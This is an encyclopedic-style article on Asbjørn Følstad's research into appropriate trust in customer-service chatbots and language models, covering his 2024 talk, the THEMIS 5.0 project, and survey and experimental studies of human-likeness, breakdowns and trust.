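# Asbjørn Følstad on human-centred AI and appropriate trust in chatbots

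## Følstad's work and his idea of trust that fits the system

Asbjørn Følstad is a researcher in Oslo at SINTEF, a Norwegian foundation for industrial and technical research, where he studies how people use and trust chatbots. Chatbots, or conversational agents, give people access to information or services through everyday language, in text or speech. Examples include the help window on a bank's website and ChatGPT. His work belongs to human-centred AI, the practice of designing and assessing AI around the needs, values and judgement of the people who use it or are affected by it. He holds that people benefit from AI when they trust a system about as much as it deserves, and that users and experts in the relevant field should help judge how much trust it deserves.

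Følstad came to the subject from psychology and human-computer interaction, as he told students at the University of Oslo in the course *Interaction with AI* (2019). He was still teaching on the course in 2021, when the university's *IN5480 lecture notes 25 August 2021* (2021) listed him as one of two lecturers. In his slides for *Interaction with AI* (2021), he names himself as leader of Human-Chatbot Interaction Design, a project that the Research Council of Norway supported from 2017.

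He also organises many of the field's meetings. CONVERSATIONS is a yearly symposium on chatbots, and the computer science bibliography dblp, in *Chatbot Research and Design Workshop (CONVERSATIONS)*, lists him as first editor of every proceedings volume from 2019 to 2024. The call for papers for CONVERSATIONS (2026), the tenth edition, in Amsterdam, also lists him first on the organising committee. He is the first-named organiser of a newer workshop, TRUST-AI, which drew 60 submissions in Bologna, according to the *Preface to the Proceedings of TRUST-AI 2025* (2025), and 45 in Bremen the following year, according to the *Preface to the Proceedings of TRUST-AI 2026* (2026).

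### The argument of the 2024 talk

Følstad put his position most compactly in a 25-minute talk on 15 November 2024, at a webinar on AI ethics and trust that the European research project ENFIELD organised. His slides, *Ethics and Trust from a Human-Centric Perspective* (2024), begin by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness. Trust is "in the eye of the beholder". It is the user's willingness to rely on a system when the outcome is uncertain and the user could lose by it. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves trust, judged by such things as accuracy, fairness and transparency. Users can trust a system more or less than it deserves. They may trust a chatbot's poor answers because it is fluent, or avoid a good chatbot because an earlier one was bad.

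Følstad argues that beneficial use depends on "adequate configuration of trust to the actual trustworthiness of the AI system". A shorter name for this is appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. Appropriate trust in a poor system is low, so the aim is not simply to get people to trust AI more.

On the slide, Følstad illustrates a mismatch with a link to a New York Times story of 8 June 2023 about a New York lawyer who faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Later that month the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. ChatGPT could write convincing legal prose at the time, but the lawyer relied on it for case law, where it was unreliable.

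People can match their trust to a system's trustworthiness only if they can find out how trustworthy it is. Følstad's third step is therefore to look for "detectable" characteristics, which somebody can use to assess whether the system meets ethical requirements. His examples are accuracy and transparency. Accuracy is the easier one to assess, at least where there are right answers to compare the system's answers with.

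Følstad presents two lists of characteristics that could make AI trustworthy. The first covers validity, reliability, safety, security, explainability, privacy, fairness and accountability. The second covers human agency, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, well-being and accountability. These are in substance the seven requirements of the EU expert group's guidelines on trustworthy AI, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) sets them out. The lists partly overlap, and Følstad does not choose between them. He asks for "balancing", first between the frameworks and then for the particular use, since different characteristics matter for a tool that predicts a patient's risk than for one that flags disinformation.

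Følstad concludes that assessing and improving trustworthiness takes a human-centred approach. Of the steps on his slides, he gives the least argument for this one. If the relevant characteristics vary with the use, somebody who knows the use has to help choose them. But that does not show that users can tell how well a given system scores on those characteristics, or weigh one against another once an engineer explains the trade-off.

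### A chatbot that is right 80 times in 100

An invented example shows what matching trust to trustworthiness requires. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One user accepts every answer and another rejects every answer. A third checks the 30 answers that look most likely to be wrong, which include 16 of the 20 errors. A fourth checks 30 answers picked at random. Assume that checking an answer always reveals whether it is right.

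| What the user does | Right answers used | Wrong answers used | Right answers lost | Checks made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Checks the 30 most doubtful | 80 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| Checks 30 at random | 80 | 14 on average | 0 | 30 |

The first user trusts the chatbot too much and the second too little. The last two may both correctly believe that it is right four times in five, yet one ends up with more than three times as many errors as the other. Følstad's formula concerns whether trust matches the system as a whole, while Microsoft (2024) defines appropriate reliance answer by answer, as users accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. A user whose trust matches the system as a whole can still do badly on individual answers when nothing indicates which ones are likely to be wrong.

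How much the user should check also depends on the stakes. Let *w* be the harm from a wrong answer and *k* the effort of checking one, measured on the same scale. Accepting everything gives a total of 20*w*, and checking the 30 doubtful answers gives 4*w* + 30*k*, so selective checking is better once *w* exceeds about 1.9*k*. Checking all 100 answers gives 100*k*, which is the lowest total once *w* exceeds 17.5*k*. The user may as well accept everything for a pub quiz but should check every line for drug doses, even though the chatbot is equally accurate in both cases. This is a good reason to take Følstad's point about context seriously.

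*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, for instance by accepting incorrect outputs. The title of *Large language models in daily life*, a questionnaire study with 223 participants that SINTEF lists among Følstad's publications, uses the term undue reliance. Here that term is broader and means relying on a system more than its quality or the user's own interests would justify. A student who wants to learn to write relies unduly on a chatbot if she lets it write all her essays, even if she is right that it is accurate.

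In a later session of the 2021 course, *Interaction with AI*, Følstad contrasted two approaches a designer might take to help users towards the right level of trust. In the first, which he called "automagic", the AI works unseen and the user never has to think about it. The second is to show, explain and give control. He also applied two published design guidelines to Kommune Kari, a Norwegian municipal chatbot. The first guideline, to make clear what the system can do, is transparency about capabilities, meaning that a chatbot says what it can and cannot do. The second, to make clear how well the system can do it, requires more and is closer to what the third user in the table needs.

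He also took the students through an experiment by Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) with an assistant that detects meeting requests in email. The researchers tried an accuracy indicator, explanations and a control that users could adjust. These designs changed what people expected of the assistant, which is decent evidence that an interface can change expectations. They improved acceptance only in the version tuned to raise few false alarms. But acceptance is not the same as appropriate trust, because a design could raise acceptance without helping anyone catch an error.

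### THEMIS 5.0: letting users choose what counts

The European project THEMIS 5.0, for which SINTEF gives Følstad as contact person, tried to turn the talk's argument into a working procedure. The Italian company Maggioli coordinated the project, which ran from October 2023 to September 2026 on a budget of just under €8 million, according to Maggioli's *THEMIS 5.0*. It dealt with hybrid decision support, where an AI system predicts or recommends and a human expert decides. The test cases were risk prediction for individual patients, port operations and the detection of disinformation in news media. Most of these systems are not chatbots. According to SINTEF's *THEMIS 5.0*, SINTEF's part was to develop tools that balance human and AI involvement to suit the demands and risks of each situation, and to make the AI's contribution easier for experts to evaluate.

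In the webinar, Følstad described a procedure in which users and domain experts first identify the characteristics that matter for their work. The assessment then covers technical qualities such as accuracy and robustness, ethical and legal qualities such as fairness, and the decision's effect on the organisation. Software combines a model of the system's risks with a calculated "trust level", which by Følstad's own distinction should be called a trustworthiness level. Users and experts receive explanations so that they can make the assessment themselves. Improvement comes through risk management, which means working out what could go wrong and changing the system to reduce that risk, guided by the user group's preferences.

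According to EPTA's *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*, the Danish Board of Technology, now Democracy X, led the work with users and other stakeholders. They took part in co-creation workshops, where future users help set a system's requirements instead of commenting on a finished product. CORDIS's *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*, the project's official report to March 2025, gives the number of participants as over 270 in one place and 188 in another, both across eight countries, and does not explain the difference. Participants also tried out chatbot prototypes in "living labs", and the project drew up personas, which are realistic profiles of users with different attitudes to AI.

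Ruston McAleer and Borotis, who worked on the project for two of its partners, report that what people asked for differed by profession. Clinicians wanted high overall accuracy and a way to tell genuine medical variation between groups from bias in the algorithm. Journalists pointed out that accuracy varies between languages. Port operators cared most that a model stays stable when conditions change, and they worried about preferential treatment of certain vessels or companies. This fits Følstad's claim that which characteristics matter depends on the use, though Ruston McAleer and Borotis give no counts and quote no participants.

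The project's tools help with the 80-in-100 problem by assessing accuracy for individual cases, as well as overall and for particular groups, so that an expert has some indication of which prediction to doubt. Another tool, the Persona Analyser, is a chatbot that asks users how they rank fairness, accuracy and robustness, and explains these technical notions with everyday examples. IMU's *New journal paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025) summarises a separate method paper from the project, which adds standard documentation cards for the use case, data, model and methods.

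The published results mostly describe requirements, prototypes and methods. The March 2025 report came out before the real-world pilots, and Ruston McAleer and Borotis do not report whether doctors or port planners relied on the AI more appropriately once they had the tools. ATC, the Greek partner that built the Persona Analyser, gives the frankest account of the difficulties. Its *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework* says that non-technical users often struggle with model-level details and trade-offs, so they cannot confidently say which improvements they want. Their input can also be biased, and many assessment tools still have trouble with generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. That last problem matters a good deal for Følstad because the chatbots most people use run on generative AI.

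There is also a conceptual worry that if trustworthiness is a property of the system, it should not depend on the preferences of whoever is assessing it. The best answer is probably to separate measurements from the weight people give them. How often a model misjudges a ship's arrival time is a fact about the model. People have to decide how much that matters relative to equal treatment of shipping companies, and port staff have a better claim to make that decision than the developers do. This answer works less well for fairness, because people first have to agree on what to measure.

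### The objection that only people can be trustworthy

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU expert group behind the guidelines, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in 2019. Krüger and Wilson quote the passage in *The problem with trust* (2022): "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)." He also worries that a good, robust AI system can help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively.

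Følstad can accept this objection to the word "trustworthiness" without giving up his central claim. If he replaced it with "measured accuracy, robustness and openness", he could still argue that people do best when they rely on a system in proportion to those qualities. The lawyer's error would be the same under either wording. People also speak of trusting a bank or a hospital, neither of which is a person, although the people who work there can make and break promises.

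However, the substitution fails for some items on his lists. Accountability appears on both, but a chatbot, unlike the company that runs it, cannot answer for the harm it does. Calling accountability a characteristic of the AI system is at best shorthand for saying that its provider is accountable.

Metzinger's practical worry is more serious, because the talk's basic distinction covers only the user and the system. A shop's chatbot might never state a falsehood but always mention the most expensive product first. It would pass a test of accuracy, yet a customer who matched her trust to its accuracy would still overpay, because she had misjudged the shop. THEMIS partly allows for this, since it assesses an AI system together with its surroundings and includes ethical and legal checks. Følstad has since addressed risks to society with his colleague Petter Bae Brandtzaeg in *Risk Society and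 AI*. But the distinction he drew in the webinar needs to include the provider to meet the objection.

Krüger and Wilson read over 100 publications on AI, society and trust, and criticise a tendency to treat public trust as a resource to extract, with little interest in whether the systems deserve it. Their sample was selective, as they acknowledge, so it shows that the tendency exists but not how common it is. Følstad's rule guards against this tendency because following it can mean trusting a system less. The official THEMIS report is less careful. It presents trustworthy AI as the way "to gain public trust" and lists increased trust among the expected benefits for users, without adding that users should trust some systems less.

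## What chatbot users said in interviews and questionnaires

Følstad's first studies of trust in chatbots had a more commercial starting point than his 2024 talk. Norwegian banks, insurers and telecom companies were putting chatbots on their websites as a first line of customer service, but observers noted that people were adopting chatbots more slowly than the industry had expected. Følstad and his colleagues reasoned that customers would use the chatbots only if they trusted them, and there was very little research on what that trust depended on.

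These chatbots came before large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. *Chatbots for Customer Service* (Følstad and Skjuve, 2019) describes two of them. They matched each question to one of several thousand prepared topics, often asked the user to choose between options, and then gave that topic's answer. Such chatbots could misunderstand a question or have no answer to it, but they did not make up new answers.

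### Thirteen interviews about trust

Følstad, Cecilie Nordheim and Cato Bjørkli interviewed 13 users of customer service chatbots for *What Makes Users Trust a Chatbot for Customer Service?* (2018). They found seven factors that affected trust, four of which concerned the chatbot itself: how well it interpreted requests and gave advice, how human-like it was, how it presented itself and how professional it looked. Human-likeness means how closely a chatbot's name, picture and style of conversation resemble a person's. Participants had mixed views on whether it helped.

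The other three factors concerned the service around the chatbot: the company's brand, security and privacy, and how risky the subject of the request was. Interviews with 13 people cannot show how much each factor matters, so the findings are useful mainly as a list of things to ask about.

### A questionnaire with 154 users

In *An Initial Model of Trust in Chatbots for Customer Service*, Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli (2019) surveyed a larger group. They invited users of four Norwegian companies' chatbots to take part at the end of their conversations, and offered them the chance to win a tablet computer. The researchers removed 21 of the 175 responses, for reasons such as being under 18 or answering carelessly, which left 154. More than half of these participants had used a chatbot only one to three times before.

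Participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements, such as "I trust this chatbot", measured trust, and the rest measured seven factors that earlier research on other technologies had linked to trust. The average trust score was fairly high, at 5.57. The researchers ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is related to trust when the other factors stay the same.

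Together the seven factors accounted for about 60% of the variation in trust between participants (adjusted R² = .60). Perceived expertise, or how knowledgeable and competent the chatbot seemed, had the largest weight, at .31. If one user rated the chatbot's expertise 1.7 points higher than another user did, and both scored the same on the other six factors, the model would predict about 0.4 points more trust for the first user. A general propensity to trust technology had a weight of .18. Perceived risk had a weight of −.17, so people who saw more risk reported less trust. Human-likeness had a weight of .17, which was of borderline statistical significance.

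The questionnaire also asked people to write down what made them trust the chatbot, and 146 gave a usable answer. Nordheim and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence in a model with three parts: the chatbot (expertise and quick responses), its environment (risk and brand) and the user (propensity to trust technology).

| Factor | Weight in the regression | Mentions in 146 written answers | In the model? |
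|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | .31 | Correct answers 41, concrete answers 24, understanding the question 14, well-phrased answers 14 | Yes |
| Propensity to trust technology | .18 | 11 did not trust chatbots or thought trust irrelevant | Yes |
| Perceived risk | −.17 | 9 | Yes |
| Human-likeness | .17 | 9 | No |
| Ease of use | .13 | No category | No |
| Predictability | .12 | No category | No |
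| Reputation | .01 | No category | No |
| Quick responses | Not measured | 27 | Yes |
| Company's brand | Not measured | 25 | Yes |
| Handover to a person | Not measured | 7 | No |
| Absence of marketing | Not measured | 6 | No |

These numbers make it hard to defend including perceived risk in the model but not human-likeness. The two had weights of the same size and the same number of mentions. The choice isn't arbitrary, because the estimate for risk was more certain and earlier theory firmly supported including it. But the study gives little reason to think that human-likeness mattered less to these users than risk did.

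The expertise result also needs some care, because the questionnaire did not separate expertise from trust very cleanly. One expertise statement, "I feel very confident about the chatbot's competence", is close to a statement of trust. When the researchers checked which statements grouped together, "I trust this chatbot" and "I experience this chatbot as trustworthy" both grouped more closely with the expertise statements than with the other trust statements. Nordheim and colleagues noticed the overlap but did not think it critical, since trust is a broad idea. Still, some of the .31 probably comes from asking nearly the same thing twice.

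The written answers are a useful check because people chose their own words, and correct answers from the chatbot still came first. However, the question, "What makes you experience trust in this chatbot?", presupposes that the person trusts it, and people who abandoned the chatbot halfway may never have reached the invitation. Both would bias the results towards satisfied users.

Some participants valued transparency about capabilities, and one trusted the chatbot because it was "honest about saying what it can and cannot do". A customer who knows that a chatbot handles only simple questions can phrase hers simply or take a complicated problem straight to a person. Among the reasons people gave, transparency fits the later aim of appropriate trust especially well, because it can lower trust as well as raise it.

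### Users who knew what the chatbot could do

Følstad and Marita Skjuve's interviews in the same year bear most directly on whether people trusted a chatbot about as much as it deserved. The two researchers spoke by phone with 24 people who had recently used one of two Norwegian chatbots. One had a human-like name and a female avatar, and the other had a robot's name and picture. Twenty participants were using that chatbot for the first time when they were invited to the study.

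Earlier research on voice assistants such as Siri had found that users often expected far too much. To the researchers' surprise, 19 of these 24 users thought the chatbot could handle simple requests and did not expect it to do what a human adviser could. One participant said a question for the chatbot "should be something simple and clear". Some had asked complicated questions anyway, knowing the chatbot would probably fail, because trying took so little effort. Using a chatbot therefore does not always show that someone trusts it, so uptake is an imperfect measure of trust.

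Følstad and Skjuve suggest two reasons why users' expectations were realistic. Both chatbots said at the start that they could help only with simple enquiries, and users could quickly see whether an answer was adequate. The first reason would support telling users what a chatbot can do, but every participant used a chatbot that gave this message, so the study has no comparison group. The interviews also took place after the conversations, so participants may have formed their realistic expectations while seeing the chatbot succeed or fail.

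Eight participants did not get what they needed from the chatbot. At its suggestion, five of them contacted a human adviser, who solved the problem. Participants did not necessarily count such a failure as a bad experience, so Følstad and Skjuve recommend using chatbots as a first line of support with an easy route to a person. Appearance mattered little to most participants, 18 of whom seemed indifferent to the avatar. Two participants did not realise until the interview that they had been talking to a machine.

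Realistic expectations of a chatbot as a whole don't show how well people judge particular answers. Følstad and Skjuve based their success figures on what participants told them, and Nordheim and colleagues did not check whether the chatbots had answered correctly. Their questionnaire opened right after the conversation, before most people could have acted on the answer, so someone given the wrong date for a loan payment could sincerely have given the chatbot the highest rating.

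These designs can therefore show how much people trust a chatbot and why they say they do, but not whether the chatbot deserves that trust. To find that out, researchers have to know which answers are correct. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people that measured reliance on correct and incorrect answers separately. Adding explanations made people rely more on both, which a trust questionnaire could easily have recorded as a success. Adding sources made them rely less on the incorrect answers.

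### Trust in the brand

In the 2019 questionnaire, one in six of the people who explained their trust in a chatbot pointed to the company behind it. "I'm trusting the service provider I contact", one wrote, and expected the chatbot to justify that trust. Nordheim and colleagues advised companies to associate their chatbots clearly with a trusted brand.

This advice fits badly with the aim of appropriate trust. A bank might put its logo on two chatbots, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%. If the logo makes customers trust both a little more, it doesn't help them tell the two apart. It may correct undeserved suspicion of the first, but customers who already trust the second too much will trust it even more.

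A bank's name is some evidence that somebody has tested its chatbot, because the bank has a reputation to lose and may have to compensate customers for bad advice. One questionnaire participant reasoned this way, trusting the people who programmed the chatbot to give it good information. That inference is sensible if the bank does test its chatbot thoroughly. But the advice to companies doesn't include thorough testing as a condition, so a company could follow it without improving its chatbot's answers.

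The paper's remarks on risk have a similar weakness. Nordheim and colleagues advise companies to take care to reduce *perceived* risk for cautious customers, and not to add features that raise it faster than users are ready for. They also report that participants wanted openness about security, which could help people judge the risk correctly. But a new feature that lets a chatbot handle personal finances adds real risk, and customers ought to perceive it.

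The difference comes from the purpose of the research. In 2019 the stated goal was to help make chatbots "a trusted and preferred channel for customer service", and more trust served that goal. By 2024 Følstad wanted users to trust a system as much as it deserves. Much of what users asked for in 2019 still fits that aim, including correct answers, honest statements of what the chatbot can do and easy access to a person. The advice about brand fits only when a company's chatbot is as good as its name suggests.

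Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, built on the factors from the 2018 and 2019 studies. They followed 27 young Swedes and Norwegians for four weeks as they used My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat. Some participants found the chatbot easier to start using because they already knew the app. Others trusted it less because they saw Snapchat as a company that wanted their data and money, and one complained that the chatbot kept sending her adverts. Over the four weeks, some became more comfortable with My AI and others more critical, changes the researchers could not have found with a single questionnaire after one conversation.

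### The chatbot as a salesperson

Gulati and Oliver (2026) make a broader version of the complaint in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, arguing that people often trust chatbots because of design choices that exploit habits of thought, rather than because the chatbot has shown that it deserves trust. People take fluent language as a sign of intelligence, respond socially to apparent empathy, and come to rely on anything that is quick, confident and easy to use. Gulati and Oliver suggest thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose goals come from the company that deploys it.

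Gulati and Oliver's paper is a short argument without new data, but the 2019 questionnaire supplies some. Quick responses were among the most common reasons people gave for trusting a chatbot, though a wrong answer can arrive as quickly as a right one. One participant wrote that "the robot's style of presentation seems professional and knowledgeable". The researchers counted this under expertise, although the participant was inferring knowledge from style, which is the habit that worries Gulati and Oliver. The expertise category, which looks like the most reassuring result in the study, therefore covers chatbots that sounded knowledgeable as well as chatbots that gave correct answers.

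The salesperson comparison goes too far for much of customer service. It works better where the company gains from a particular answer, as a shop often does. When one participant in 2019 wanted to find an international bank account number, the bank wanted him to find it too, since otherwise he might have phoned. Correct answers were also the most common reason for trust in the questionnaire, so users were paying attention to substance as well as style, as far as they could judge it.

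In 2019, only six participants said they trusted the chatbot because it was not trying to sell them anything. Nordheim and colleagues left this factor out of their model but predicted that it would matter more if chatbots became "tireless marketers". Gulati and Oliver cite recent announcements that support this prediction, saying that advertising may appear in the output of widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT. They want companies to disclose their commercial intent.

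They also argue that telling users about a chatbot's limitations and error rates may reduce trust by spoiling an illusion of competence. If the goal is appropriate trust, this is no objection to transparency, since correcting the illusion is part of that goal. But a company that pays for a chatbot to reduce phone calls may care more about uptake, and being open about limitations may lose it users.

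### Newer studies of language models

Language models generate their answers, and the false ones can be as fluent as the true ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. Users of the older chatbots could usually see when the system had failed to help, but a hallucination may show no sign of being wrong. One of the two explanations for users' realistic expectations in 2019 therefore no longer holds.

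Three newer studies that SINTEF lists among Følstad's publications deal with language models. *LLM-Powered Conversational AI in Customer Service* (2025) examined what potential users expected of customer service chatbots built on language models. Their expectations were modest, and were based partly on experience with existing chatbots and partly on what they knew about language models. The study recommends managing expectations and choosing uses where the technology performs well. The two sources encourage different expectations. Customers who remember a clumsy older chatbot may underrate what a new one can do, and that experience won't prepare them for a chatbot that can invent an insurance condition.

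*LLM Hallucinations in Conversational AI for Customer Service* (2025) classified the types of hallucination that can occur in customer service and surveyed 274 potential users about them. All types could undermine trust. Respondents considered wrong information especially serious, above all when it could harm the user.

The chatbot company boost.ai, whose researchers co-wrote the study, gives more detail in a blog post, *Orchestrating trust*. It reports that people rated factual errors as more severe than misunderstood requests, self-contradictions or omissions, and were particularly concerned about errors involving money. They were more forgiving of errors that were immediately obvious, provided that they had another way to get help. The post also recommends software that sends sensitive questions to rule-based chatbots, the sort of product boost.ai has an interest in selling. Its best point,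 which holds regardless of that interest, is that an omission is minor only if the user notices it. A customer who is told that her insurance covers her, but not that she needs the most expensive plan, is as badly misled as if the chatbot had made up the cover. A survey can show that people dislike such errors, but measuring how many they notice requires a test with real answers.

The third study, *Large language models in daily life* (February 2026), asked 223 people in open-ended questions how language models affected them. They described gains in productivity, creativity, learning and the quality of their work, and said it helped to hand over some of their thinking. Some also described self-doubt, less confidence in their own skills, guilt and a poorer view of themselves. Many saw the models as useful tools they could do without, and had deliberate strategies for keeping their independence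 and abilities.

The researchers interpret these answers using self-determination theory, the psychological theory that people need autonomy, competence and connection to others. On this view, a student who lets a chatbot write all her essays loses practice and may also come to feel that she can't write one herself.

However, feelings are an uncertain guide to undue reliance. One person may feel guilty about harmlessly using a chatbot to tidy up a shopping list, while another feels fine about handing over every difficult decision. Enock and Margetts report survey findings in *Large Language Models in the UK* that users increasingly turn to AI for personal support, emotional advice and companionship, which makes undue reliance a more pressing worry.

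*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examined people who treat language models as authorities on subjective personal questions, and warned that users may not realise they increasingly do this. The researchers therefore used interaction logs to see how far people involved AI in forming their own judgements. In an experiment with 520 participants, those with warmer and more positive views of AI were more likely to use it as an oracle. This association does not show whether making a chatbot seem warmer would make people defer to it more.

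## Experiments on human-likeness, chatbot failure and trust

In the 2019 questionnaire, people who thought a chatbot was human-like trusted it slightly more, but this result does not show that one caused the other. Someone who has just received a good answer may rate the chatbot higher on everything. An experiment avoids this problem by changing one feature of the chatbot and assigning people to the different versions at random. A large difference in trust between the groups then probably comes from that feature.

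Følstad has published two experiments on human-likeness, chatbot failure and trust with Effie Law of Durham University and Nena van As, who worked for the chatbot company boost.ai. Both ran a chatbot on boost.ai's platform for a fictional bank, Boost Bank. The experiments examined conversational breakdown, when a chatbot fails to understand the user or give a relevant answer. Breakdowns were common in chatbots of this generation. *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots* (Law, Følstad and van As, 2022) cites case reports in which customer service chatbots misread 14–28% of messages and gave no help in 16–25% of conversations.

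### Robin and the automated agent

For the 2022 experiment, the researchers recruited 251 people online, most of them in Britain and the United States. Each participant asked the chatbot about loan interest rates, then how to apply for a loan, and finally for an appointment with an adviser. The three tasks took just under six minutes on average.

About half the participants talked to "Robin", a chatbot with a human avatar and a friendly style full of greetings and thanks. The others saw an abstract icon and read impersonal messages from an "automated customer service agent". Both versions quoted the same interest rates.

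The researchers also varied how well the chatbot handled the question about applying for a loan. In one version it answered straight away. In another, a breakdown with repair, it failed to understand, asked the participant to rephrase and then answered. In the third it failed a second time and gave up. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they could depend on, rely on and count on the chatbot, both for each task and for customer service in general.

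| Chatbot | Interest rates | Loan application | Appointment | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like, no breakdown | 5.98 | 5.64 | 5.61 | 5.32 |
| Human-like, repaired breakdown | 5.37 | 4.88 | 5.38 | 4.84 |
| Human-like, unrepaired breakdown | 5.83 | 1.40 | 5.21 | 3.46 |
| Plain, no breakdown | 5.24 | 4.77 | 5.23 | 4.72 |
| Plain, repaired breakdown | 5.32 | 4.55 | 5.32 | 4.59 |
| Plain, unrepaired breakdown | 5.16 | 1.33 | 5.06 | 3.29 |

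When the chatbot gave up, trust for that task fell almost to the lowest possible score, whichever style it used. For the next task, which went smoothly, trust was back above 5. Law and colleagues call this recovery "trust resilience".

The swing in trust ratings is less dramatic than it looks. One of the statements was about relying on "the support provided by the chatbot", and the chatbot had provided none, so a score near 1 largely describes what happened. Trust also recovered for a different task, since nobody asked about loan applications again. Because participants rated all three tasks at the end, they may have rated the failure lower partly by contrast with the successes.

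Averaged over both styles, overall trust was about 1.7 points lower after an unrepaired breakdown than after a conversation with no breakdown. Participants mostly associated the failure with the task where it happened, and thought somewhat less of the chatbot in general. This seems fairly sensible, because someone who refused to book appointments through the chatbot because it could not explain loan applications would be giving up a service that worked.

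Human-likeness mattered much less, raising overall trust by about 0.4 points. It also did not protect trust when the chatbot broke down, although earlier research on social robots and other artificial agents had suggested it might. Law and colleagues conclude that companies should not expect a more human-like chatbot to earn much more trust, and should put effort into repair. They accept that a human-like style may have other uses, such as making conversations more enjoyable.

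The small effect of human-likeness on trust counts against it if the aim is appropriate trust. For the question about interest rates, both styles gave the same information equally quickly, but participants trusted the human-like version more because of how it presented the answer (5.73 out of 7, compared with 5.24 for the plain version). The difference is small, but the human-likeness was also mild. Even when everything went well, participants rated Robin only 4.35 out of 7 for seeming human. After an unrepaired breakdown they rated it 2.92, lower than the plain chatbot that worked. A voice, or a language model that can hold a long conversation, might have a larger effect.

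Boost.ai's blog post on the study, *How to make a chatbot sound more human?*, slightly overstates the findings. It tells companies that trust after repair is the same as if no breakdown had occurred. This is roughly right for overall trust, where the difference was not statistically significant. For the loan question itself, however, trust after repair was about half a point lower than without a breakdown, and that difference was significant. Repair in the study also always worked at the first attempt, which real repairs do not always do. The post ends by promoting boost.ai's course on conversational repair.

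Law, van As and Følstad, in *Effects of Prior Experience, Gender, and Age on Trust* (2023), looked again at the same 251 participants, so their results do not independently test the earlier ones. Gender and age made no significant difference to overall trust. Overall trust was strongly related to satisfaction with earlier chatbots, averaging 3.28 among the least satisfied third and 5.41 among the most satisfied. But the researchers asked about earlier chatbots after the session with Boost Bank, and they acknowledge that the session may have affected people's memories. This may have happened, because in the 2022 figures the group with the smooth, human-like chatbot reported the highest satisfaction with chatbots they had used before.

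### Higher stakes and later failures

The second experiment examined whether a breakdown does more damage when the task is more critical, and whether its timing matters. In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) first asked 63 people to rate 60 banking tasks for complexity, risk and the need for personal treatment. They then used the ratings to pick three high-criticality tasks (a bank card stuck in a cash machine, an unknown transaction and car insurance for a trip abroad) and three low-criticality tasks (loan interest rates, automatic payments and the cost of changing bank).

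In the main experiment, 257 people in Britain each did one set of three tasks. The chatbot failed without recovering in the first, second or third task, or did not fail at all. The failure always occurred in the task about an unknown transaction or the one about automatic payments, and the researchers varied that task's position. A participant who reported a strange transaction would read "Did you mean: make a transaction?", then a request to rephrase, and finally a message that the chatbot could not help.

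This time participants rated their trust immediately after each task, which removes the concern about side-by-side ratings. In the table, scores for high-criticality tasks come before those for low-criticality tasks.

| Breakdown | Trust, task 1 | Trust, task 2 | Trust, task 3 | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.90 / 5.37 | 4.46 / 5.74 | 5.58 / 5.61 | 5.1 / 5.3 |
| In task 1 | 1.10 / 1.04 | 6.14 / 5.78 | 5.53 / 6.13 | 4.3 / 4.4 |
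| In task 2 | 5.83 / 5.49 | 1.03 / 1.14 | 5.02 / 5.85 | 3.8 / 3.9 |
| In task 3 | 5.84 / 5.34 | 5.27 / 5.67 | 1.18 / 1.19 | 3.3 / 3.7 |

The collapse and recovery in trust both reappeared. Overall trust was lower the later the breakdown came, even though everyone who experienced a breakdown saw the same two successes and one failure. Følstad and colleagues suggest that people remember a recent failure more vividly, or that successes after a failure restore trust, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, people judged the chatbot by something besides how often it worked. Giving recent evidence more weight makes sense if a system is changing, but this chatbot had no time to change in a session of about twelve minutes.

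The article also speculates that people rate a task less harshly after a late breakdown than after an earlier one. This seems to be based on an error, because one table repeats the overall trust scores where the ratings for the third task should be. The third-task ratings elsewhere in the article, 1.18 and 1.19, are about as low as those for earlier breakdowns.

Task criticality had no significant effect on overall trust or on how much it fell. This surprised the researchers because participants had said beforehand that the high-criticality tasks required more trust and that they were less likely to use a chatbot for them. The experience of success or failure may have outweighed those first impressions. It is at least as likely that the stakes did not feel real, because nobody had actually lost a card or money. One participant felt "slightly frustrated but relieved it's only an experiment".

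One result also suggests that people considered the stakes. In the high-criticality group with no breakdown, trust dropped to 4.46 for the unknown transaction, which the researchers attributed to the nature of the task. The chatbot's reply may also have contributed, since for an outgoing payment it only asked for details and promised that a representative would be in touch.

Participants also rated their emotions on nine-point scales. Their ratings of pleasantness and control fell by about two points after a breakdown and recovered after the next success. For example, in the group that experienced a high-criticality breakdown first, pleasantness fell from 6.88 to 4.64, then rose to 7.00. How excited or calm people felt hardly changed. They described themselves as "frustrated" and "annoyed" after the breakdown, and some as "relieved" after the recovery.

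Emotion predicted trust in most of the successful tasks but in none of the failed ones, which the researchers found perplexing. Nearly everyone gave a failed task the lowest trust score, so there was almost no variation in trust for emotion to predict.

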